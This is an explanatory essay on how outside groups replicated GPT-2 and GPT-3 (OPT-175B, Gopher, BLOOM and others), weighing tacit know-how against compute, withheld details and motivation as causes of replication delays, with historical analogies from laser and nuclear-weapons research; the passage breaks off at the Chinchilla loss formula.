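# Outside replication of frontier language models as evidence about tacit training know-how

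## The models, and the kinds of knowledge needed to train them

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its abilities come from training on an enormous body of writing, not from rules written by programmers. Only a few laboratories train the most capable models, called frontier models. When one laboratory produces a model with new abilities, others usually try to match it. Replication means training a new model with the same design as an existing one and comparable performance. An outside group is any team that did not build the original, from a large company to a collection of volunteers. Outside groups have tried to match GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI described in May 2020, and later OpenAI's first reasoning model, a type of language model that works through a problem at length before answering. The time they needed and the problems they had are evidence about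 tacit know-how, which is skill that people have not written down and may be unable to write down fully.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. Training software feeds in real text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Over billions of tokens, the average error, called the loss, falls quickly at first and then very slowly.

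This first and largest stage is pretraining. Post-training covers the later stages that shape a model's behavior and skills, for instance by training it on model answers that people have written or by rewarding good answers. GPT-3 in its original form had only the first stage. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the pretrained network its tasks as plain text, sometimes with a few worked examples, and left further training on specific tasks to later work. Its basic figures are these:

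| Feature | GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion, in 96 layers |
| Training text | 300 billion tokens |
| Text per parameter update (batch size) | 3.2 million tokens |
| Longest passage the network handles at once | 2,048 tokens |
| Computation for training | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Hardware | V100 GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft provided |

Compute, the computation that goes into training, comes in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Anyone can estimate the total for a model of this type from two published numbers. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two operations. The software must then work backward through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error. That requires two further sets of calculations,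 one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results, and each costs about as much as the prediction did. Three times two is six, so the compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. With the slightly more exact parameter count that Brown and colleagues used for this purpose:

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, because it typically adds less than 10 percent to the computation. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about ten years to finish the computation.

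Laboratories shorten those years by dividing the work among many graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. They also have to divide the network. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, far more than any GPU could hold in 2020, so OpenAI's engineers split both the layers and the individual matrix multiplications across a cluster, a large group of GPUs with fast connections between machines. Because hardware breaks down and programs crash, the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and whatever else it needs to resume. A team can restart from the latest checkpoint after a crash, or go back to an older one after a loss divergence, in which the loss rises and does not recover on its own.

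*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one discussion participant compared work at this scale to experiments at large particle accelerators, which also need many people with different training. Mistakes are expensive in both. OpenAI's staff tried to remove passages from GPT-3's training text that overlapped with the tests they planned to give it, but a bug in the filter let some through, and by the time they found it, retraining the model was too expensive. Even the first team to build a frontier model gets very few full-scale attempts, and so very little practice.

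Much of what that team learned is nevertheless codified knowledge, meaning it is written down in papers, code, logs or manuals. Brown and colleagues published the settings of the run. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, rises to 0.00006 over the first 375 million tokens, then falls to a tenth of that value over 260 billion. The batch size starts at 32,000 tokens and grows to its full value over the first several billion. They also gave the update algorithm, Adam, with its constants and the limit on the size of the gradient in each update. An engineer elsewhere could copy all this into a configuration file. It is much less certain that the engineer would then get GPT-3, and similar doubts have a long history outside computing.

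### Tacit knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognize a familiar face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. In an article for *Reviews of Modern Physics*, Polanyi argued that this is because we know some things only by relying on them while we attend to something else, and they lose their meaning when we look at them directly.

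Sociologists later looked for this kind of knowledge in laboratories. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser. This is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, and a Canadian defense laboratory had announced it in 1970. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although a considerable literature existed and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Collins concluded that people do not pass on such skills through writing.

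Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser. Successful builders often did not know which features of their own apparatus mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which its builders had thought insignificant until an experienced visitor noticed it. Builders were also told that some features were necessary when they were not. One laboratory found it impossible to machine electrodes to the precise curve it had been told it needed, while an American group succeeded with lengths of aluminum banister rail. The field was new, as the training of very large networks was in 2020, and Collins conceded that the case probably suited his thesis unusually well because scientists had not yet absorbed the field's skills during their apprenticeships.

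In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of weapons programs and designers' recollections to argue that nuclear weapons design depends on judgment that older designers pass to younger ones in person. They concluded that after a long enough break, the world would have to reinvent the bomb, at least in part, because it could not be copied from documents alone. A version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with nearly fifty current or retired weapons laboratory staff. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he could not.

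MacKenzie and Spinardi's best-known case is the Soviet bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium design. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they point out that the Soviet team set out simply to copy this design and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. But they add that the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The four years therefore reflect industrial capacity as well as skill, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. Differences in compute make it similarly hard to isolate the role of skill in replicating language models.

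The weapons record also contains evidence against a strong version of the thesis. Five countries besides the United States had tested nuclear explosives by the time of the study, mostly without much personal contact with an earlier program, and MacKenzie accepts that their first tests all seem to have worked. He and Spinardi also acknowledge that some of the designers' testimony came from people who were resisting a ban on testing, and that a crude weapon might need much less judgment than a refined one. The need for tacit knowledge seems to have made newcomers redo much of the work, but it did not stop the determined ones.

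### Unwritten, withheld and unnoticed

A later study by Collins, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), followed a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat it, and a Glasgow group managed it in 1999 only after exchanging visits with the Moscow team. Collins defined tacit knowledge broadly, as whatever passes between scientists by personal contact but cannot be, or has not been, set out in words, diagrams or formulae. This included what he called concealed knowledge, meaning tricks that scientists prefer to keep to themselves or that journals have no room to print. He thought this category philosophically dull and set it apart from the other four. It matters a great deal for language models, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether a laboratory is keeping secrets or has skills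 it cannot put into words.

In the strict sense, tacit know-how excludes secrets. If the loss jumps halfway through a run, an engineer who has watched many runs may judge that it will settle, or that the team should go back to a checkpoint and lower the learning rate, but may be unable to say what in the curve led to that judgment. A newcomer learns this skill by practice or by working beside someone who has it. It need not stay tacit. Collins observed that scientists come to recognize and explain some of what they had been doing without noticing, and that they build other parts into ready-to-use equipment.

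Withheld knowledge is written down inside a laboratory but kept from outsiders, and it takes no special skill to use. GPT-3's training text included two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, which supplied 16 percent of the training mix. Brown and colleagues gave their sizes, 12 billion and 55 billion tokens, but described them only as coming from the internet. With a list of titles, outsiders would have known which books were used. The laser builders also withheld information. The Canadian laboratory's laser first worked in 1968 but was classified until its announcement two years later. One of the laboratory's scientists told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Secrecy therefore partly explains Collins's finding that papers were insufficient.

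Other information is published but doesn't change anyone's plans. Before GPT-3 appeared, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had already reported that loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve as compute grows. Other researchers saw that doubling model size had gained only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and concluded that much more hardware and data was not the way forward. Brown and colleagues then trained GPT-3, which was ten times larger than any earlier model of its kind, and raised the best LAMBADA score from 68 to 76 percent, or 86 percent with worked examples in the prompt. The critics had noticed scaling but read the evidence differently, so "unheeded" may be the better word, but either way a would-be replicator does not make an attempt. Similarly, a journal rejected the first article on the TEA laser after a referee found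 it not particularly interesting.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. The GPT-3 paper credits Aditya Ramesh with experiments on loss scaling, a technique that keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero during training, but its appendix on training settings doesn't mention the results. OpenAI may have recorded them internally, Ramesh may have developed an intuition for the problem that he never wrote down, or the experiments may have found nothing worth reporting. An outsider who later struggled with the same problem could not tell which of these had happened.

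Outside groups may be late to match frontier models because they lack unwritten skill, or mainly because they lack compute, because the leaders withhold information, or because they did not try sooner. The reason affects how much a laboratory helps its rivals by publishing a method. If skill is the main obstacle, a detailed paper helps rivals only a little, while the departure of an experienced engineer may help them a lot. If compute is the obstacle, a rival with enough chips can soon manage without the paper or the engineer.

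## What a replication delay can and cannot show about skill

The argument from delay works by elimination. If a group has a description of another group's achievement and the means to repeat it, but still takes a long time, the description must have left out something the group had to learn for itself. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned this way about both the British and Soviet atomic bombs. Several British scientists had worked on the American design, and Britain began by trying to copy it, but its project took longer than the original and produced a significantly different bomb.

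Skill takes time to acquire. According to the CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, an essay on nuclear weapons programs, the time a program spends learning gives governments time to think and act. It is much less safe to infer from a delay that a program was acquiring skill, because a delay can have other causes, as it did in the Soviet case.

### Two views of the barrier

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the independent AI writer Gwern (2020) argued that competitors could copy such work relatively easily if they wished, but added in parentheses a warning to "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes". Gwern thought that Google and its sister company DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people, and lacked only "the courage of their convictions". The essay as a whole therefore supports motivation better than skill as an explanation for a delay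 in replication.

A fuller case for skill rests on the know-how, working practices, internal software and relationships with other organizations that leading laboratories build up. Rivals cannot easily buy these, and outsiders see little of them. If training becomes more complicated, the established laboratories' advantage should grow. The record of new laboratories is ambiguous. Anthropic set up the infrastructure to train large models in less than a year, which suggests that the barrier is low, but its founders had already done such work at OpenAI.

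Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure company-specific advantages statistically. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and fitted this equation:

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

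The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, the developer effect measures what one company consistently adds, and the remainder is specific to the single model. A developer effect of d is equivalent to multiplying the company's compute by 10^(d/0.79). Microsoft's effect is 1.41, so it got about as much from its compute as small developers would have got from 60 times more. For the Chinese company DeepSeek, the factor is 2.3.

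These large numbers measure more than skill. Mertens and colleagues' developer effect includes good datasets, fine-tuning methods and stronger "teacher" models as well as good engineering, and a company can buy some of these or keep them secret. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimated effect is only slightly larger than its standard error, so these companies may have had no advantage. Efficiency also varies about 40-fold among models from the same company. Some of those models may have had specialized purposes, but the variation would probably be smaller if a company's know-how reliably produced efficient models.

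The best-known argument that skill protects no company from its competitors came from Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. He circulated a memo there in early April 2023 (Fortune, 2023), and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked copy a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. "We have no secret sauce," Sernau wrote. Researchers regularly left Google for other companies, so he thought Google should assume that those companies knew everything it knew. He added that hobbyists and academics were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

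Most of Sernau's examples have little to do with pretraining. The outsiders started from LLaMA, a model that Meta trained and that leaked in March 2023, and adapted it with LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it trains only a small set of extra parameters. Meta had already done the part that takes the most compute. Sernau called retraining from scratch "the hard path", mainly because of its cost. His one example of pretraining from scratch was a set of GPT-3-style models from the chip company Cerebras. His remark about departing researchers fits the opposite view just as well, because knowledge that leaves with people may be knowledge that nobody wrote down. Patel and Ahmad added a note that they disagreed with the memo.

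*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, makes a more careful case for putting compute first. It concludes that "compute is the biggest factor for which companies can compete at the capabilities frontier". It accepts that ideas spread through gossip, hiring and reconstruction from public information, but argues that they spread in both directions, so a laboratory with ten times the compute of its rivals also learns from them and keeps most of its lead.

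Epoch AI gives an example of reconstruction from biology. A small academic team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but not its exact architecture or training methods. Within seven months the team had built RoseTTAFold, using perhaps half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with about 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Lacking details and experience clearly did not prevent the team from building a good imitation. The ten-point gap could be due to the missing details, the missing experience or the smaller amount of compute.

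Mertens and colleagues also find that compute matters most at the frontier, where they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to scale. The best model in their data scored 30 percent in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and 85 percent in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. Their compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, though scale remains dominant without those estimates, and they excluded reasoning models. Any regression like this may also attribute to compute results that required skill as well, because only a team that can keep thousands of chips working on one training run can release a very large model.

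### What a lag consists of

The delay between a model's first appearance and an outside group's match includes the time the group takes to notice the result, decide to copy it, obtain compute, recover details that the first laboratory withheld, acquire the necessary skill, run the training and publish. Only one of these seven steps is about skill, and the total delay does not show how much of the time that step took.

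Noticing a result and deciding to replicate it can take longer than the technical work. Gwern saw remarkably little interest among researchers when the GPT-3 paper came out, and counted 152 days, up to 26 October 2020, in which no model came close to GPT-3. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that once a scientist knows a problem has an answer, he is already "some 50% of his way" toward it. By that reasoning, the GPT-3 paper removed much of the difficulty for anyone who took it seriously, whatever it left out about method.

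A replication delay can't be shorter than the time it takes to train the model. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day of release would need to train its own, which might take three months. Other steps overlap, so a team that practices on small models while it waits for chips may gain a great deal of skill without lengthening the delay.

Skill and compute can also replace each other to some extent. At 2022 cloud prices, GPT-3's computation would have cost about $0.82 million on Nvidia's A100 chips, had the chips run at their theoretical top speed throughout. A real project costs roughly

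$0.82 million × K × D ÷ U

where U is the fraction of top speed that the team achieves, K is the compute for the whole project divided by the compute for the final run, and D is the price paid as a fraction of the full rental price. An expert team with its own hardware might manage U = 0.5, K = 2 and D = 0.3, for a total of about $1 million. A less practiced team that rents its chips might have U = 0.3, K = 5 and D = 0.63, and would pay about $8.6 million. These values are illustrative. With them, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about two in the difference and skill for a factor of about four. A generous sponsor could cover the extra cost, and the group's inexperience might then hardly appear in the lag.

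The number K also makes it hard to separate the two main views. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can study their rivals' published work. Teams learn what works partly by running experiments, so a laboratory short of compute is likely to lack practice too.

### OPT-175B's 23 months

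OPT-175B is the model that Meta built as a copy of GPT-3. OpenAI's paper appeared in late May 2020 and Meta's in early May 2022, a replication lag of about 23 months. Outside estimates divide it as follows:

| Part of the lag | Length |
|---|---|
| From GPT-3's paper to the start of Meta's project | 16 to 17 months |
| Project work other than training time | about 45 days |
| Training time | 33 days |
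| From the end of training to Meta's paper | about 4 months |

The project itself took Meta's core team of 11 people 78 days, while OpenAI's core team of about 25 took an estimated 92 days on GPT-3. Unlike in the bomb programs, the copy was slightly quicker than the original. We cannot infer from this that Meta had little to learn, or that it spent the 16 or 17 months before the project learning.

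The 78 days are a poor measure of learning because a team can bring experience from earlier projects. Meta's researchers had been training much smaller language models since before GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, offers clearer testimony. Over the same period, it trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, and used only about a third of its compute on preliminary work, a low share for such a group. Stella Biderman, a leading contributor, explained that the team had learned a lot from training smaller models and had probably been a bit lucky. Timing only the final project would have missed most of that learning.

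The earlier 16 or 17 months are no better as a measure, because several other things changed during them. In April 2021 a group of researchers explained how to combine different ways of dividing a network among thousands of GPUs, and their open-source software, Megatron-LM, became part of Meta's code. OpenAI had not released the tools it used for GPT-3, so some of what a copier would have had to work out alone in 2020 had been codified by the time Meta began. Training had also become cheaper, mostly because the A100 had replaced the older V100. The estimated cost was $12 million for GPT-3's final run and $1.7 million for Meta's. A company with all the necessary skill might reasonably have waited for the lower price, or had other priorities. The dates alone don't show whether Meta spent most of that time practicing, waiting or uninterested.

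The four months after training cannot reflect difficulty in training the model, because Meta already had it by then. They did, however, delay everyone who wanted to use it.

### What each view predicts

A single lag is compatible with almost any explanation. Better evidence comes from situations in which the explanations lead to different expectations. The table gives the expected outcome if each obstacle were the main one:

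| Situation | Unwritten skill | Compute | Withheld details | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team has the full recipe and enough chips | It often fails at first | It succeeds | It succeeds | It succeeds if it tries |
| A rival hires people who trained the original | The lag shrinks a lot | Little changes | The lag shrinks a lot | Little changes, unless they persuade the rival to try |
| The first laboratory publishes its methods in detail | Little changes | Little changes | The lag shrinks a lot | The lag shrinks if the paper attracts attention |
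| A newcomer arrives with plenty of money | It struggles for some time | It catches up quickly | It struggles until it finds the details | It catches up soon after it decides to |

Publication is a better way than hiring to tell tacit know-how from secrets, because an engineer who changes jobs takes both along. A complete paper discloses the secrets, so any difficulty a well-equipped team still has in replicating the model is probably a matter of skill.

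Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, compared how quickly manufacturing firms moved a production process to new sites with how quickly competitors imitated the product. Processes that were easy to write down and teach moved faster within the firm. The time to imitation depended on how much of the process knowledge competitors already shared and on how continuously the innovator improved the product or process. If language models are similar, an outside group can also be late because the leader keeps improving its models, even when nothing about the original model is hard to learn.

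### Missing and misdated cases

Laboratories often keep their training dates secret. GPT-3 may have finished training around October 2019, and an OpenAI employee later confirmed that the company had delayed the paper. Measured from one finished model to the other, OPT-175B's lag would be about 27 months instead of 23. Late publication of the original therefore makes an imitator look faster than it was, while late publication by the imitator makes it look slower. In October 2020 Gwern judged that DeepMind lacked the vision to build something like GPT-3, but DeepMind trained Gopher, a larger model that outperformed GPT-3, in November and December of that year and published it a year later. Going by publication dates, the lag would be some 18 months for work that took about seven.

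Failures are harder to find than successes, since a team that gives up has little reason to write a paper. Averages of known replication delays include only the groups that finished, so they make copying look easier than it was. Even a well-documented failure may be hard to interpret. EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at 20 billion parameters. Sid Black, who did the most work on the model, at first said the group could probably have succeeded with more GPUs, and later put the chance at 40 to 50 percent. Outsiders are unlikely to judge any better whether the group lacked chips or expertise.

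Most organizations never tried to replicate GPT-3. By late 2022, Meta and EleutherAI had the only known projects that had clearly aimed to copy it, though other companies had built comparable models to their own designs. Some of the rest will have lacked interest or money, and others may have stayed out because they doubted that their engineers could do it. Skill would then have been a complete barrier for this last group, but they have no replication delay to measure.

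## How long other groups took to reach GPT-3's level

### The copies of GPT-2

Outsiders replicated GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, within months. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the model on 14 February and explained that the company would withhold the full 1.5-billion-parameter version for fear of malicious uses, so anyone else who wanted a model like it had to train their own.

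Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own version of GPT-2 in spring 2019. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) that he had never worked with GPT-2's type of network or with TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The project took him about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800. A Google program gave him free use of a TPU cluster more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used, and he trained his model on it for about a week.

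Leahy first presented the result as a replication. OpenAI then helped him measure it, and his *Addendum* gives the perplexity scores below. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next words, so lower is better.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy blamed his training setup and his hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training starts. OpenAI's paper had left him unsure about some of these, including how the learning rate changed during the run. He had also replaced the Adam update algorithm with one that needed less memory, and he admitted to "several rookie mistakes" in his evaluation. He thought the faults in the model would be easy to fix, but he decided not to continue and never tested this.

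Two master's students at Brown University, who also had no experience of language modeling, got a much better result a few months later. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that their copy had perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They too had free chips from Google and an incomplete paper, and they tried several times to get answers from GPT-2's developers without success. But instead of writing their training software from scratch, they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group, and kept its hyperparameters almost unchanged. Those settings had already worked on a similar amount of text, and the students could use them without knowing why they worked, so the published code made up for both the missing details and the students' inexperience.

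In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. The Brown students valued the compute for their copy at about $50,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), put the cost of OpenAI's original run at about $43,000, and by January 2026 he could train a slightly better model for about $73. GPT-3's final run cost a few hundred times as much as GPT-2's. A student with free chips could no longer attempt a replication, so GPT-3 is a test of what groups with more resources could do.

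### Ben Cottier's study

Most of what outsiders know about how long other groups took to reach GPT-3's level comes from Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. Cottier spent about 500 hours on it and consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He did detailed case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and surveyed 13 "GPT-3-like" models he could find up to 1 September 2022.

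Cottier defines a GPT-3-like model as a dense network (one that uses every parameter in every prediction) that generates text one token at a time and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about three times that much, so the definition also includes somewhat smaller projects.

Cottier's definition of replication is much stricter. The developer must start from random parameters, use an identical architecture and come within 2 percent of the original on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B only just qualified, averaging about 2 percent below GPT-3 on 14 benchmarks. Cottier called the threshold somewhat arbitrary. He chose it partly because Meta had described OPT-175B's performance as comparable to GPT-3's, so meeting the threshold doesn't independently confirm Meta's claim.

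Many of Cottier's figures are rough. He warned that the accompanying database was incomplete and did not necessarily use the most reliable sources available. For most estimates, he gave a range that he thought 90 percent likely to contain the true value, and the top of the range is often ten times the bottom. Some entries rest on very little research, such as about half an hour of searching for one Korean model and two hours for a Chinese one. His order of events is more reliable than his cost estimates, which are more reliable than his judgments about what caused the delays.

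### When each group got there

The table gives the main dates. The numbers in parentheses are approximate months since OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020. The last column gives Cottier's overall judgment of each model.

| Model and developer | Finished training | Published | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2020 (7) | December 2021 (18) | Better |
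| HyperCLOVA, Naver | about May 2021 (12) | May 2021 (12) | Possibly as good, in Korean |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo, AI21 Labs | about June 2021 (12) | August 2021 (14) | Similar |
| PaLM, Google | about November 2021 (18) | April 2022 (22) | Better |
| OPT-175B, Meta | January 2022 (19) | May 2022 (23) | Similar |
| BLOOM, BigScience | July 2022 (25) | July 2022 (25) | Similar |
| GLM-130B, Tsinghua University | by August 2022 (26) | August 2022 (26) | Probably better |

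Between Jurassic-1-Jumbo and PaLM, Microsoft and Nvidia together finished a model that Cottier thought was at least as powerful as GPT-3, and the Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu each finished one too.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, was the first after OpenAI to announce a model at GPT-3's level, but DeepMind had finished Gopher about five months earlier. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months sooner, and OpenAI four months sooner. Both companies seem to have waited partly because they wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model.

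OPT-175B was the only one of these models whose developers set out to copy GPT-3; the others emulated it. Cottier suggests that laboratories that could have made a copy preferred to build something larger, in another language or with a new method, because such a model is more useful and easier to publish. The 23 months therefore measure the time until somebody both wanted a replica and finished one, and give little evidence of how soon a capable group could have reached the same level.

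Gopher's seven months are a better guide to that, though not a perfect one. The model clearly matched GPT-3, beating the best earlier results on 81 percent of the tasks in a DeepMind comparison that included GPT-3's results. But some of the learning must have taken place before the seven months began in May 2020. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that the laboratory had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

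A more surprising case is AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup that had raised about $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a model with 178 billion parameters. It finished the model only about a year after the GPT-3 paper. A small company could evidently do without any unwritten knowledge OpenAI's engineers had, or learn it within a year.

HyperCLOVA's place in the table is less secure. One database put its training compute at 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, which would be too little for a GPT-3-like model. The usual rule gives a much higher figure from the parameters and tokens in Naver's own announcement:

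6 × 204 billion × 560 billion ≈ 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Cottier settled on about 5 × 10²³ and was only 50 percent confident that the model was at least as powerful as GPT-3.

Cottier's survey also covers PanGu-α, although it is not among the 13 models that met his definition. Huawei built this Chinese model with academic and government partners at about the same time as Gopher. It had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. Its compute was therefore about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's. Cottier considered three explanations for the short training run about equally likely: the developers ran out of time, ran out of money, or hit a technical problem they did not know how to fix. Only the last would be evidence of missing know-how, and it can look exactly like a lack of funds.

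### Compute, expertise and belief

Rethink Priorities ranks access to compute as the main obstacle to developing GPT-3-like models, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. It considers datasets and ideas much less important, because data was comparatively cheap and other developers had published most of the ideas needed. If this ranking is right, the delay had little to do with developers withholding knowledge.

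Every group that succeeded had between $1 million and $10 million to spend on compute, which is one argument for ranking compute as the most important factor. Cottier was 85 percent confident that all publicly known GPT-3-like models came from AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, or from collaborations with such companies. He knew of none that academics, volunteers or a government laboratory had built alone.

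He also estimated that an average project spent $1.7 million on salaries and 16 times as much on total compute, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 81 times. Collecting a raw dataset like GPT-3's would have cost about $660,000.

The comparison with salaries is weak evidence about skill, as Cottier acknowledged. A salary is the price of an engineer who is available to hire. If only a few dozen people have trained a model of this size, and most of them don't want to change jobs, a lack of expertise can stop a project even if salaries are a small part of its budget. The success of well-funded companies is ambiguous too, because they had experienced engineers as well as money.

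GLM-130B offers more direct evidence that a lack of compute delayed replication, because its developers at Tsinghua University were ready to train but had been waiting for chips. They obtained a sponsor for their computing on 26 April 2022, started training on 6 May and announced the finished model on 4 August, 100 days after the sponsor's offer. They must have prepared most of their software beforehand, and by 2022 they could draw on two years of other groups' publications.

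The evidence that expertise mattered comes mainly from testimony and the composition of the teams. Cottier judged that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more, and that about 40 percent of its members had to work on infrastructure, such as dividing the network among chips or making training more efficient. A researcher who trained large models at an AI safety laboratory told him that universities' main difficulty was hiring engineers who could build the software. The researcher also thought a newcomer would need enough compute to train the model several times, "since the first try will probably not work".

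That remark describes one barrier as both a lack of skill and a lack of compute. A group without experience can still succeed if it has enough compute for a few failed training runs, because it gains experience from them.

DeepMind and Google faced a different obstacle. Rethink Priorities, like Gwern, concluded that both had the means but did not believe that models like GPT-3 would be so useful or that scaling would bring such predictable gains. Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether such a model would have been a priority. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, while DeepMind took seven. Cottier attributed the difference to how much attention each had been paying to scale.

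He also tried to estimate how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 was. The average trend in training compute pointed to a model of its size 25 months later. After an allowance for unusually large projects the trend pointed to only two months later, and one researcher's remark suggested 12. Cottier gave these estimates weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The result depends heavily on the weights, which he chose himself. He separately guessed that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. These numbers are uncertain, but the interviews and dates also suggest that the best-equipped rivals acted after they saw that scaling worked, and that DeepMind then needed only months to reach GPT-3's level.

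Cottier's list of things that sped up the development of these models also starts with publicity. Interest in GPT-3 grew most when people began posting examples of its output on Twitter, some time after the paper came out. Sponsorship is second on the list. French research agencies gave BigScience, the open collaboration behind BLOOM, computing time worth about $3.4 million. Free tools for large-scale training are third. Meta, AI21 Labs, BigScience and EleutherAI all used code from Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which may help explain how AI21, a small company, developed its model so quickly.

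### What the original and the copy cost

Cottier's cost estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, with their 90 percent intervals, are as follows:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute for the whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

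The copy's final run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's by the central estimates, though the intervals are wide enough that it could have been anywhere from about 2 to 22 times cheaper. Better chips can account for most of the difference. Meta's A100s could each perform 312 trillion operations per second, compared with 125 trillion for OpenAI's V100s, and had more than twice the memory. Cottier thought these improvements together could make an A100 up to six times as efficient. Little of the saving is then left to attribute to what Meta learned from OpenAI's paper.

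Spending on the whole project would be more revealing, because inexperience should appear there as failed runs and extra experiments, but Cottier did not have those records. For both companies, he assumed that the whole project needed about three times the compute of its final run, with a range of two to five, based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. A researcher at an industrial laboratory told him that a team learning from scratch might need ten times as much compute for preliminary work as for the final run. If OpenAI was in that position in 2019 and Meta was not in 2021, the true gap between the two projects was wider than the table shows.

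The team sizes could be off by about half in either direction. Cottier counted the people in the two papers' contribution lists, leaving out those who only studied social bias or wider effects. Meta's smaller team had tools that OpenAI had to build for itself, so the drop from 25 people to 11 may reflect codified knowledge more than individual skill.

By the time Meta published OPT-175B, its design was already out of date. In March 2022 DeepMind's paper on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers had been making their networks too large and training them on too little text. The paper fitted this formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens:

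loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

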